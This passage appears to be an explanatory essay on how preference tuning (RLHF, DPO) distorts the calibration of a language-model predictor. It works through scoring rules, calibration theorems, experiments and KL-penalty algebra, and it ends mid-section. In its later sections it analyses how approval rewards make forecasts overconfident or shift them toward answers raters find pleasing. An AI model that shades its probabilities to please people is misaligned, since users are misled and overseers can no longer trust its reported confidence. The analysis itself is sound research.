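# How tuning on human approval degrades a predictor's calibration when the two share weights

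## A scored predictor and the layers that speak to people

A probabilistic predictor takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true. Some recent designs for AI systems put a predictor at the centre and surround it with components that deal with people. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, describes one such design. Developers usually train the components that deal with people to produce outputs that people like. This becomes a problem when those components and the predictor are parts of one neural network, because training aimed at the wording may also shift the probabilities.

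Suppose a user types, "Is the new migraine drug going to make it?" An answer to that can't be scored, because the question doesn't specify the drug, the regulator or the deadline. A query-interpretation layer turns it into an exact statement, such as "The US Food and Drug Administration will approve drug X for migraine in adults on or before 30 June 2027." The predictor takes this statement and returns a probability of 0.70. An explanation layer then writes a paragraph telling the user that the drug met its main goal in two large trials, that the agency has approved similar compounds before, and that a question about liver safety is still open.

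According to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the query-interpretation layer has to produce valid statements, which assert a property of the world that is either true or false. "Red is the best color" fails this test, but adding context can repair it, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Writing a valid statement still involves choices. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that a forecast of rain depends on how much rain counts and over what area, and that these choices involve value judgements. For drug X, somebody has to decide whether approval for a narrower group of patients would count.

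By July 2027 the agency will either have approved the drug or not, and anyone can then compare the 0.70 with the result. A reader can check some sentences in the explanation, such as whether both trials met their goals, but no event settles whether it gave the liver question the right weight or was the right length. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer, with asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, where developers fall back on human preference. An explanation is partly like each, but much of what makes one explanation seem better than another is a matter of preference. The query-interpretation layer is in a similar position, since the user is the best judge of whether the exact statement captures the question.

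### Scoring the number

A single rejection would not show that 0.70 was wrong. Höltgen asks what separates a prediction of 0.6 from one of 0.9, given that the event either happens or doesn't, and finds the difference in groups: of 100 events at 0.6 one expects about 60 to occur, and of 100 at 0.9 about 90. A forecaster is calibrated when such expectations hold, so that claims at 70% come true 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

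P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

"Confidence" here means the probability a classifier gives to its chosen answer, which suits multiple-choice tests. For a yes-or-no statement, we can use the probability of "yes" instead. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal represents a group of forecasts that came true less often than their probability implied.

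Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Take a forecaster who has assessed twenty statements about drug approvals:

| Forecast | Statements | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

ECE weights each gap by the share of forecasts in its row:

ECE = (5/20 × 0.00) + (10/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0.10) = 0.075.

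Real predictors produce many values, so Guo and colleagues sort forecasts into equal-width intervals, called bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The result depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

ECE has a worse weakness. Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about individual drugs. Eleven of the twenty statements came true, so a second forecaster who knew only this base rate and gave 0.55 to every drug would have an ECE of zero, better than the forecaster in the table. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recall a stronger result that Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. Some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather turns out to be, without using any meteorology.

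The Brier score is a better measure here. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.2075 and the base-rate forecaster 0.2475, so the order reverses. Foster and Hart explain why by splitting the score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. The refinement part is the variation in outcomes among statements that received the same forecast, and is low when the forecaster has separated likely approvals from unlikely ones.

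The parts are 0.0075 and 0.20 for the forecaster in the table, and 0 and 0.2475 for the base-rate forecaster. If the first forecaster changed its 0.70 forecasts to 0.60 and its 0.90 forecasts to 0.80, its score on these statements would fall to 0.20, even though it had learned nothing new about drugs.

Log loss, the other common score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.70 has a loss of 0.36 if the agency approves the drug and 1.20 if it does not. A forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6 if the agency rejects the drug, so log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

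Both are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

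p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report q, and it is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.70, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for an exaggerated report of 0.90.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. The linear score, for example, gives the forecaster the probability it assigned to whatever happened. If the forecaster's honest probability is 0.70, reporting it scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1.00 scores 0.70. Because the linear score rewards the forecaster for reporting more certainty than it has, Gneiting and Raftery reject it as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

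### Three numbers with one name

For a language model, "the model's probability" can mean any of three things. Many disagreements about whether training has damaged a model's calibration arise because people measured different ones.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After any stretch of text, it assigns each possible next token a probability, called a token probability. Given the statement about drug X and the question "True or false?", it may assign 0.70 to the token "True". LawZero cautions that this number measures how likely the text is to continue in a certain way, which is not by definition the probability that the claim is true. Token probabilities are most useful when a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test.

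The probability of a single token is not enough to score a free-form answer, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The paper's method samples many replies to one question, uses another model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and counts how often each answer appears. If seven in ten replies about drug X reduce to "yes", the share of repeated samples for "yes" is 0.70. When the reply is a single token and the sampling procedure doesn't alter the model's probabilities, this share approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. The two can differ when an answer has several wordings or the model reasons at length before giving it.

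Stated confidence is the figure the model writes out, such as "I'd put this at about 70%." The model generates this figure as ordinary text, so it need not match the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. A model can write "70%" while assigning a probability of 0.95 to the token "True".

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the token probability a model gives an answer can vary widely with the text before it. Across five open models and four question-answering datasets, Kim and Kang held fixed each model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was correct, and varied only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token score or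 the stated confidence had the lower ECE.

Earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token confidence had disagreed. Kim and Kang cite Tian and colleagues, who found stated confidence better calibrated, and Ni and colleagues, who found token confidence better on less common questions. Differences in where researchers read the token probability may explain some of the disagreement. A report of a model "losing its calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure of confidence was used and with what prompt.

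### From predicting text to pleasing readers

A neural network is a calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training needs a loss, which measures how bad an output was. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step doesn't account for anything else a weight helps to compute, unless the loss includes a term for it.

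A base model is trained only to predict text. It continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

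Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the first step in turning a pretrained predictor into a model that speaks to people. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining and changing only the data. To build the explanation layer this way, a developer would train the model on well-written explanations of forecasts.

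Good examples take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences. The language model produces pairs of answers, people mark the better one in each pair, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it exploits its flaws. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically the model from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

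Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same marked pairs but no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the language model can be trained directly on the pairs, by raising the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training adjusts the model most on pairs it currently ranks the wrong way round. A reference model again limits how far the trained model drifts.

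Rafailov and colleagues write that a language model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies. Preference training is meant to move the model's output away from the frequencies in its data. That aim is sensible for an assistant, but a predictor's whole value lies in matching frequencies, so the effect of preference training on a predictor at least deserves a close look.

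RLHF and DPO are forms of approval tuning, meaning further training on what people prefer or on a model's predictions of what they would prefer. Many post-trained models have also had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a problem such as a sum or a coding task. This is not approval tuning, so approval tuning may not account for the whole difference between a base model and the finished product.

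Suppose one network does all three jobs in the drug example. Raters compare two drafts of the explanation, one that dwells on the liver question and one that mentions it briefly and sounds more confident, and they prefer the second. The training program computes a gradient from their choice and adjusts the weights, including some that also compute the 0.70. The update can therefore change the forecast, even though Drug X's chance of approval is the same as before and nobody asked for a different forecast.

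Approval tuning aimed at one output may still change the scored probabilities, and such a change is a leak. Leaks are not inevitable, since a network with billions of weights might learn a more agreeable style almost entirely through weights that have little effect on the forecast. Few measurements have been published. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented an effect of RLHF on calibration, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public documents for recent releases in nine model families. We therefore have to rely on the mechanics of training and on outside experiments to judge whether training the text alters the probability when one network interprets the query, produces the probability and writes the reasons.

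## Why training on prediction alone tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Approval tuning can only damage calibration that a model already has. Base models are well calibrated on many kinds of question, and it isn't obvious why, since no term in their training loss measures whether their 70% answers are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple offer an explanation. It depends on which loss the developers used, so it also shows which kinds of further training it does not cover.

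Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a hundred questions, and the top answer is right sixty times. If we score only whether the top answer was right, the average log loss is 0.696. A probability of 60% would have reduced it to 0.673. As with the drug forecaster's score, this improvement requires only a rule that turns 70% into 60%. Training is a very long series of small changes that lower log loss, so it would be surprising if none of them made an improvement this simple. A well-trained model should therefore have few gaps of this kind between confidence and accuracy.

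### Calibration without perfect forecasts

True probabilities are calibrated and minimise log loss, but this is not enough to show that a model trained to minimise log loss will be calibrated, because no real model gets close to the true probabilities of everything it predicts. At best, training finds the lowest loss among the functions the model can compute, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a minimum can be badly calibrated.

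Their counterexample uses logistic regression, a statistical model that turns an input into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are negative, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. An S-curve can't follow these steps, so the best-fitting curve climbs steadily through the middle region, where the true probability is flat. Where the curve gives 0.70, only half the cases are positive. A model that gave 0.5 to every case would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher, so training moves away from it. The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, nevertheless described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss.

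Logistic regression fails here because it cannot apply a correction such as "turn 0.70 into 0.50" to its own output. Błasiok and colleagues build their positive result on this observation. They define a post-processing as any function that takes only a forecast and returns a revised one, and they call a predictor locally optimal if no post-processing lowers its expected loss. They prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally optimal. The reason is that correcting a miscalibrated forecast lowers the loss, for example by replacing 0.70 with 0.60 when statements forecast at 0.70 come true 60% of the time. If every group of forecasts already matches its frequency, each forecast is the best single number for its group and no replacement helps.

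Local optimality is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. The forecaster who gave 0.55 to every drug is locally optimal, because revising that one number can't separate likely approvals from unlikely ones.

Real predictors are only roughly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for the squared error behind the Brier score. Let G be the reduction in squared error available from gradual post-processing, in which the size of the correction changes no faster than the forecast itself. Let S be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that avoids bins. Then

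S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

For the forecaster in the earlier table, S is 0.075 and G, the amount by which its Brier score fell when it lowered its two overconfident forecasts, is 0.0075. Because of the square in this formula, a predictor within 0.01 of the best available squared error could still have a smooth calibration error of 0.1, so training has to come quite close to local optimality before the guarantee is useful.

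### Applying the idea to a language model

Nakkiran and colleagues define a model's confidence in an answer as the share of repeated samples that give that answer, in any wording. To apply the theory to this kind of confidence, they need an adjustment that acts on whole replies. Their adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply that expresses the top answer by e^τ, where τ depends only on the current confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

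The effect on log loss is easy to work out. Take the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the fraction on which its top answer is right. The adjustment changes the average loss on those questions by

log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy. With c at 0.70 and a at 0.60, the slope is positive, so a negative τ lowers the loss. The best τ multiplies the weight of the top answer's replies by about 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 60% and the loss by 0.023 per question, the same reduction as before. When c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex, no other τ gives a lower loss.

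Nakkiran and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a language model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers on a given set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss on those questions. They also prove an approximate version. The theorem applies to every language model, regardless of its training.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a weaker result with a shorter argument. They take all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold and multiply those probabilities by a common factor. The size of the slope of the log loss with respect to this factor is then the difference between how often the model's own output lies above the threshold and how often real text does. If the two frequencies differ, some rescaling would lower the loss. This test covers only one threshold, so a model could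 pass it and still be miscalibrated elsewhere.

### What remains a conjecture

The theorem links calibration to local optimality but gives no reason to think that actual base models have either. To argue that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made any adjustment it could easily learn. "Easily" here means roughly that training a low-rank adapter could teach the model the adjustment. A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the model while the original weights stay fixed.

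Błasiok and colleagues, who proposed an earlier form of this assumption, called it "informal and speculative". A partial result supports it. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then applying those adjustments to the lowest-loss network in a somewhat larger family would reduce its loss only slightly. But nobody has shown that ordinary training finds the lowest-loss network.

The assumption of local optimality fits some earlier evidence. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that image classifiers of the time were overconfident despite being trained on log loss. Developers of those classifiers cared about the error rate and often kept training after the loss on unseen images had begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises. On this account, the old classifiers were locally optimal only on their training images, while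 base language models are close to locally optimal on new text too. This explanation is reasonable, though it was made after the fact.

The argument requires that no easy adjustment to the model would lower its loss further, which is a stronger condition than a low loss. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a bound from Braverman and colleagues under which a model with a small average error per token can, in the worst case, still have badly miscalibrated uncertainty over a long passage.

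### Why the answer has to be predictable in advance

An image classifier can lower a predicted probability from 70% to 60% at its last layer, but a language model has to make the same change one token at a time, starting with the first token, when it has not yet produced an answer.

Suppose a model's reply about drug X can open with "Approval" or "Regulators", each with probability 0.5. Replies that open with "Approval" end up meaning "yes" 90% of the time, and replies that open with "Regulators" do so 50% of the time, which makes 70% overall. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjusted model must multiply each token's probability by

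1 + (e^τ − 1)·g,

where g is the chance that a reply containing that token, after everything written so far, will end in the top answer. Here the factors are 0.68 for "Approval" and 0.82 for "Regulators". After rescaling, the two openings have probabilities of 45% and 55%. Applying the same formula to every later token brings the overall chance of "yes" to exactly 60%.

The formula is simple, but it requires the values 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70 before the model has written a word. It has been proved that if the network can compute these values, a small additional circuit can do the rest, but not that training will produce that circuit. The argument therefore gives reason to expect calibration only where a model can estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't tell which answer is correct. A model seems easily able to do this when asked for the capital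 of France, but probably can't for a long calculation, because it has to work through the steps to find out what answer it will give.

The argument applies only to the probability of the top answer, because calibrating the whole distribution over answers would take too many adjustments to learn. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. How often an answer appears in text matches how often it is true only where the text is reliable, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if a model were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The drug example is even harder because the training text can't contain the agency's decision, and their experiments included no questions about future events.

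### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five worked examples. The researchers asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought). For each question they drew 50 replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and recorded the most common answer and its share of the replies. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a smoothed version of ECE.

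Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, so the two measures of confidence seem to behave differently here.

The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern, along with some oddities:

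| Version and answer style | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 may be unreliable. A model can reach that figure only if its samples are almost unanimous and almost always wrong. Qwen models often reasoned at length when asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded the long replies, so the remaining replies may be unrepresentative. The sentence rows are a safer comparison, and their error still rises from about 0.02 or 0.03 to about 0.5.

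To test the argument about predictability, the researchers trained adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to output, straight from a GSM8K question, the answers the model would eventually give. The model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter came close to the model's own distribution of answers. Five models and three answer styles give fifteen points, but most of those with large errors were chain-of-thought runs, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between styles. The most informative point is probably the 0.5-billion-weight model answering in sentences. It did no step-by-step reasoning, yet its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor, as the argument implies.

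### What preference training takes away

The Qwen3 table combines all the stages of post-training, so a comparison within one lineage is more useful. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT versions were both better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

We would expect this ordering from the theory. SFT keeps the next-token log loss, so the argument about unused improvements still applies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds the condition that the data must be representative. Log loss pulls a model towards the frequencies in its training examples, and the frequencies in a developer's example answers may differ from those in the questions users ask. DPO replaces log loss with a preference objective, so an adjustment that would lower log loss may not improve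 that objective, or may even worsen it.

The comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-weight models, and the DPO stage changed the data as well as the objective. Still, it shows that most of the damage to calibration in that family occurred after SFT, which comparing a base model with a finished chat model could not show.

Preference training removes the reason to expect calibration, but this does not show that the resulting model is miscalibrated. A model could go through DPO and finish with its top-answer probabilities still locally optimal, perhaps because the preferences concerned only tone. Nakkiran and colleagues say explicitly that their theory does not rule out calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they write that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically break" calibration. This is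 a rather broad summary of their experiments, since SFT is also an instruction-tuning procedure and harmed Mistral-7B's calibration much less.

We also can't predict from the theory how much calibration will degrade, or whether a model will become overconfident or underconfident. That depends on how a preference reward shifts probabilities. But the theorem applies to all models, so if a post-trained model is miscalibrated, some adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its log loss. At least in principle, we could repair the miscalibration without teaching the model anything new.

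### Chain-of-thought breaks calibration too

A model can be poorly calibrated without being tuned on approval. In the table, the Qwen3 base models, which had received no preference training, had calibration errors of 0.03 or less when they answered directly and 0.20 or more when they reasoned first about the same questions. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the inability of a model that must reason to reach an answer to estimate the distribution of its answers before it starts.

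*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers some related evidence. In Qwen3 models, the preference for a final answer settled before the answer appeared in the text, but this was partway through the reply, too late to guide the first token.

Where the base models were miscalibrated, they were mostly underconfident. When a base model produced 50 chains of reasoning for one GSM8K question, the most common answer was almost always right, but many chains made mistakes and reached other answers, so the most common answer's share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

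Other researchers have found that reasoning makes models overconfident, and part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes a "tunnel vision" effect. Once a model has written one line of reasoning, the probability it gives to an answer depends on that line and no longer reflects uncertainty about which line it might have written. Sampling many lines of reasoning restores that uncertainty. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, fits this account. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings, but it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all sixteen model-dataset combinations that allowed a comparison.

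Nakkiran and colleagues, who also measured agreement between samples, found both that improvement and the opposite effect. Compared with answering in a sentence, chain-of-thought raised the error of the Qwen3-8B base model from 0.031 to 0.203 and lowered the error of its post-trained version from 0.507 to 0.126. A plausible explanation is that reasoning makes the samples more varied, which harms a model whose confidence was about right and helps one that was far too confident.

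Reasoning doesn't always spread a model's errors out. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a chain of reasoning over 74,944 samples. It found that reasoning concentrated the errors, which made agreement among a model's answers a less reliable sign of being right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy, though mainly in small models on problems designed to trap them.

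A predictor that reasons at length before giving its probability may therefore be miscalibrated even if nobody ever tunes it for approval. Studies that measure the effect of approval tuning also have to hold the answer style fixed. If we compared the Qwen3-8B base model (0.203) with its post-trained version (0.126), both using chain-of-thought, post-training would appear to improve calibration, but it clearly appears to worsen calibration when the same two models answer in sentences.

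## How an approval reward moves a probability

During preference training, a model's probabilities are no longer tied to the frequencies in its data. How far and in which direction they move depends on what raters reward and how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. We can calculate the change exactly in a simple case, where the model answers the statement about drug X with "yes" or "no" and the reward applies directly to that answer.

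### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model).

The old model is the reference model. If p is the old probability of a reply and q is the new one, the KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

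If a reply earns reward r, the quantity to maximise is the average of r − β·log(q/p) over the new model's replies. Define

q* = p · exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β·log(q*/p) + β·log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, p cancels and leaves

β·log Z − β·KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula.

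With only two answers, Z drops out as well:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (r_yes − r_no)/β.

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70%, −0.85 at 30% and 2.2 at 90%.

Because β divides the reward, a small reward can have a large effect when β is small. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started its RLHF runs with β at 0.01 for one model and 0.05 for another. At 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 shifts the log-odds by 2, which moves a forecast from 0.50 to 0.88.

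The formula gives the point where training would end if the network could represent any set of probabilities and training continued until nothing improved. Real runs stop well before that, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

In practice the reward usually goes to a whole reply, explanation included. The formula then applies to each reply separately, and the new probability of "yes" depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that say yes. An answer can therefore gain probability just because a few of its explanations are unusually appealing. Suppose β is 1, every explanation for "no" earns a reward of 1, and explanations for "yes" earn 0 or 2 equally often. Both answers have the same average reward, but the probability of "yes" rises from 0.70 to 0.78, because the exponential raises the weight of the good "yes" explanations more than it lowers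 the weight of the bad ones.

### Raters who always prefer the truth

To go further, we need to know how preferences turn into rewards. Most RLHF reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The log-odds of preferring A are therefore simply r_A − r_B.

Suppose the raters are as good as we could hope for. They look up what happened and always prefer the true answer. Among a hundred past statements that resemble the one about drug X, "yes" was true of seventy. A reward model that can't tell these statements apart will learn that raters prefer "yes" 70% of the time, and the reward difference that fits this is 0.85. If the old model already gave "yes" a calibrated 0.70, training adds 0.85/β to log-odds that were 0.85 to begin with. More generally, when raters prefer each answer as often as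 it is true,

new log-odds = (1 + 1/β) × old log-odds.

At β = 1 the log-odds double, so a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.845. At β = 0.05 the log-odds grow 21-fold, and even a forecast of 0.55 becomes 0.985.

A calibrated model can become overconfident even when raters reward only the truth. The reward repeats evidence that the old forecast already took into account, so multiplying the odds counts that evidence twice. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds would be correct if the reward contained new evidence about the drug.

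The result is pure sharpening, which raises forecasts above 0.5, lowers those below it, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. A sampling temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so a temperature above 1 reverses the sharpening. Setting T to 1 + 1/β, which is 2 in the example, restores every forecast to its old value. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of one of their RLHF models, as we would expect if most of the change had been sharpening.

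### Preference collapse

The same formula can distort how a model represents people's preferences. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether the new model chooses each answer as often as people do, which is a different standard from calibration. At β = 1, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times the share of raters who prefer it, rescaled so that the two answers sum to 1. The new model matches the raters only if the old model was evenly split. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the model assigns apples a probability of 90% and oranges 10%. The formula would produce this if the old model's probabilities were about 79% and 21%.

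If the old model strongly favors one answer, the new model can remain far from the raters' preferences. For example, if the old model gave an answer a probability of 1% and 70% of raters prefer that answer, the new model gives it only 2.3%. If the old probability is exactly 0 or 1, no reward can change it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, because the model disregards one of the two answers completely.

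Language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, so we should read the limiting result as a tendency. That result also depends heavily on β. With β at 0.1 and the same raters, the answer that started at 1% would end at 98%, which overshoots the raters in the other direction. With no penalty, a 51% majority of raters is enough to make the model give the majority answer every time.

A better reward model would not solve this, because the distortion occurs even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training target is wrong. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the optimum reproduces the raters' preferences. For raters who always prefer the truth, this would restore the original 0.70.

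It is less clear how much of this applies to a predictor. When the researchers sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the old model's relative preference was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect this is partly due to length, because a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes a long reply much less probable than a short one. A predictor that answers with a single token doesn't have this problem. But Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that the collapse also carries over to multiple-choice answers.

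### A preference for typical text

Sharpening doesn't require raters to know anything about the truth. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and they write the reward as

r = true quality + α × log p + noise,

where p is the probability that a base model gives the reply and α measures the bias towards typical text. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised optimum gives

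q* ∝ p^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When two answers are equally good, the second factor cancels, so tuning multiplies the log-odds by γ. Raters who always prefer the truth had the same effect as α = 1 would have here. If α is 0.57, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.79 when β is 1 and 0.997 when β is 0.1.

The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

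This is good evidence that α is positive in these data. It is weaker evidence that raters are biased, because likely text may be clearer or better organised, and matching on correctness doesn't control for that. The estimate also uses the log-likelihood per token of often long replies, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so we shouldn't expect inserting 0.57 into the formula to predict how much a one-word forecast sharpens.

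More data would not remove such a bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves it. The paper's own experiments concern SFT and showed no consistent bias towards collapse. Depending on the model and dataset, the output after SFT could be more or less varied than the target.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when they should have chosen evenly among several. For some targets, the gap in log-odds between options exceeded 14, or odds of about a million to one. Sharpening can't create a gap from an exactly even split, but it can enlarge a small one. At β = 0.01, approval from truth-preferring raters would multiply log-odds by 101, enough to turn a split of 53.5 to 46.5 into a gap of 14.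 A direct reward for one option could also produce such a gap. The models had been through several kinds of post-training, so we can't tell from this result which happened.

### Raters who prefer a pleasing answer

Now suppose raters like to hear that a migraine drug will be approved, and give "yes" the same reward whether or not it is true. The reward difference no longer depends on the old forecast, so training adds a constant to the log-odds. If the constant is 2, a forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.76.

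| Old forecast | Raters always prefer the truth (β = 1) | Raters like "yes" (shift of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.451 |
| 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.760 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.985 |

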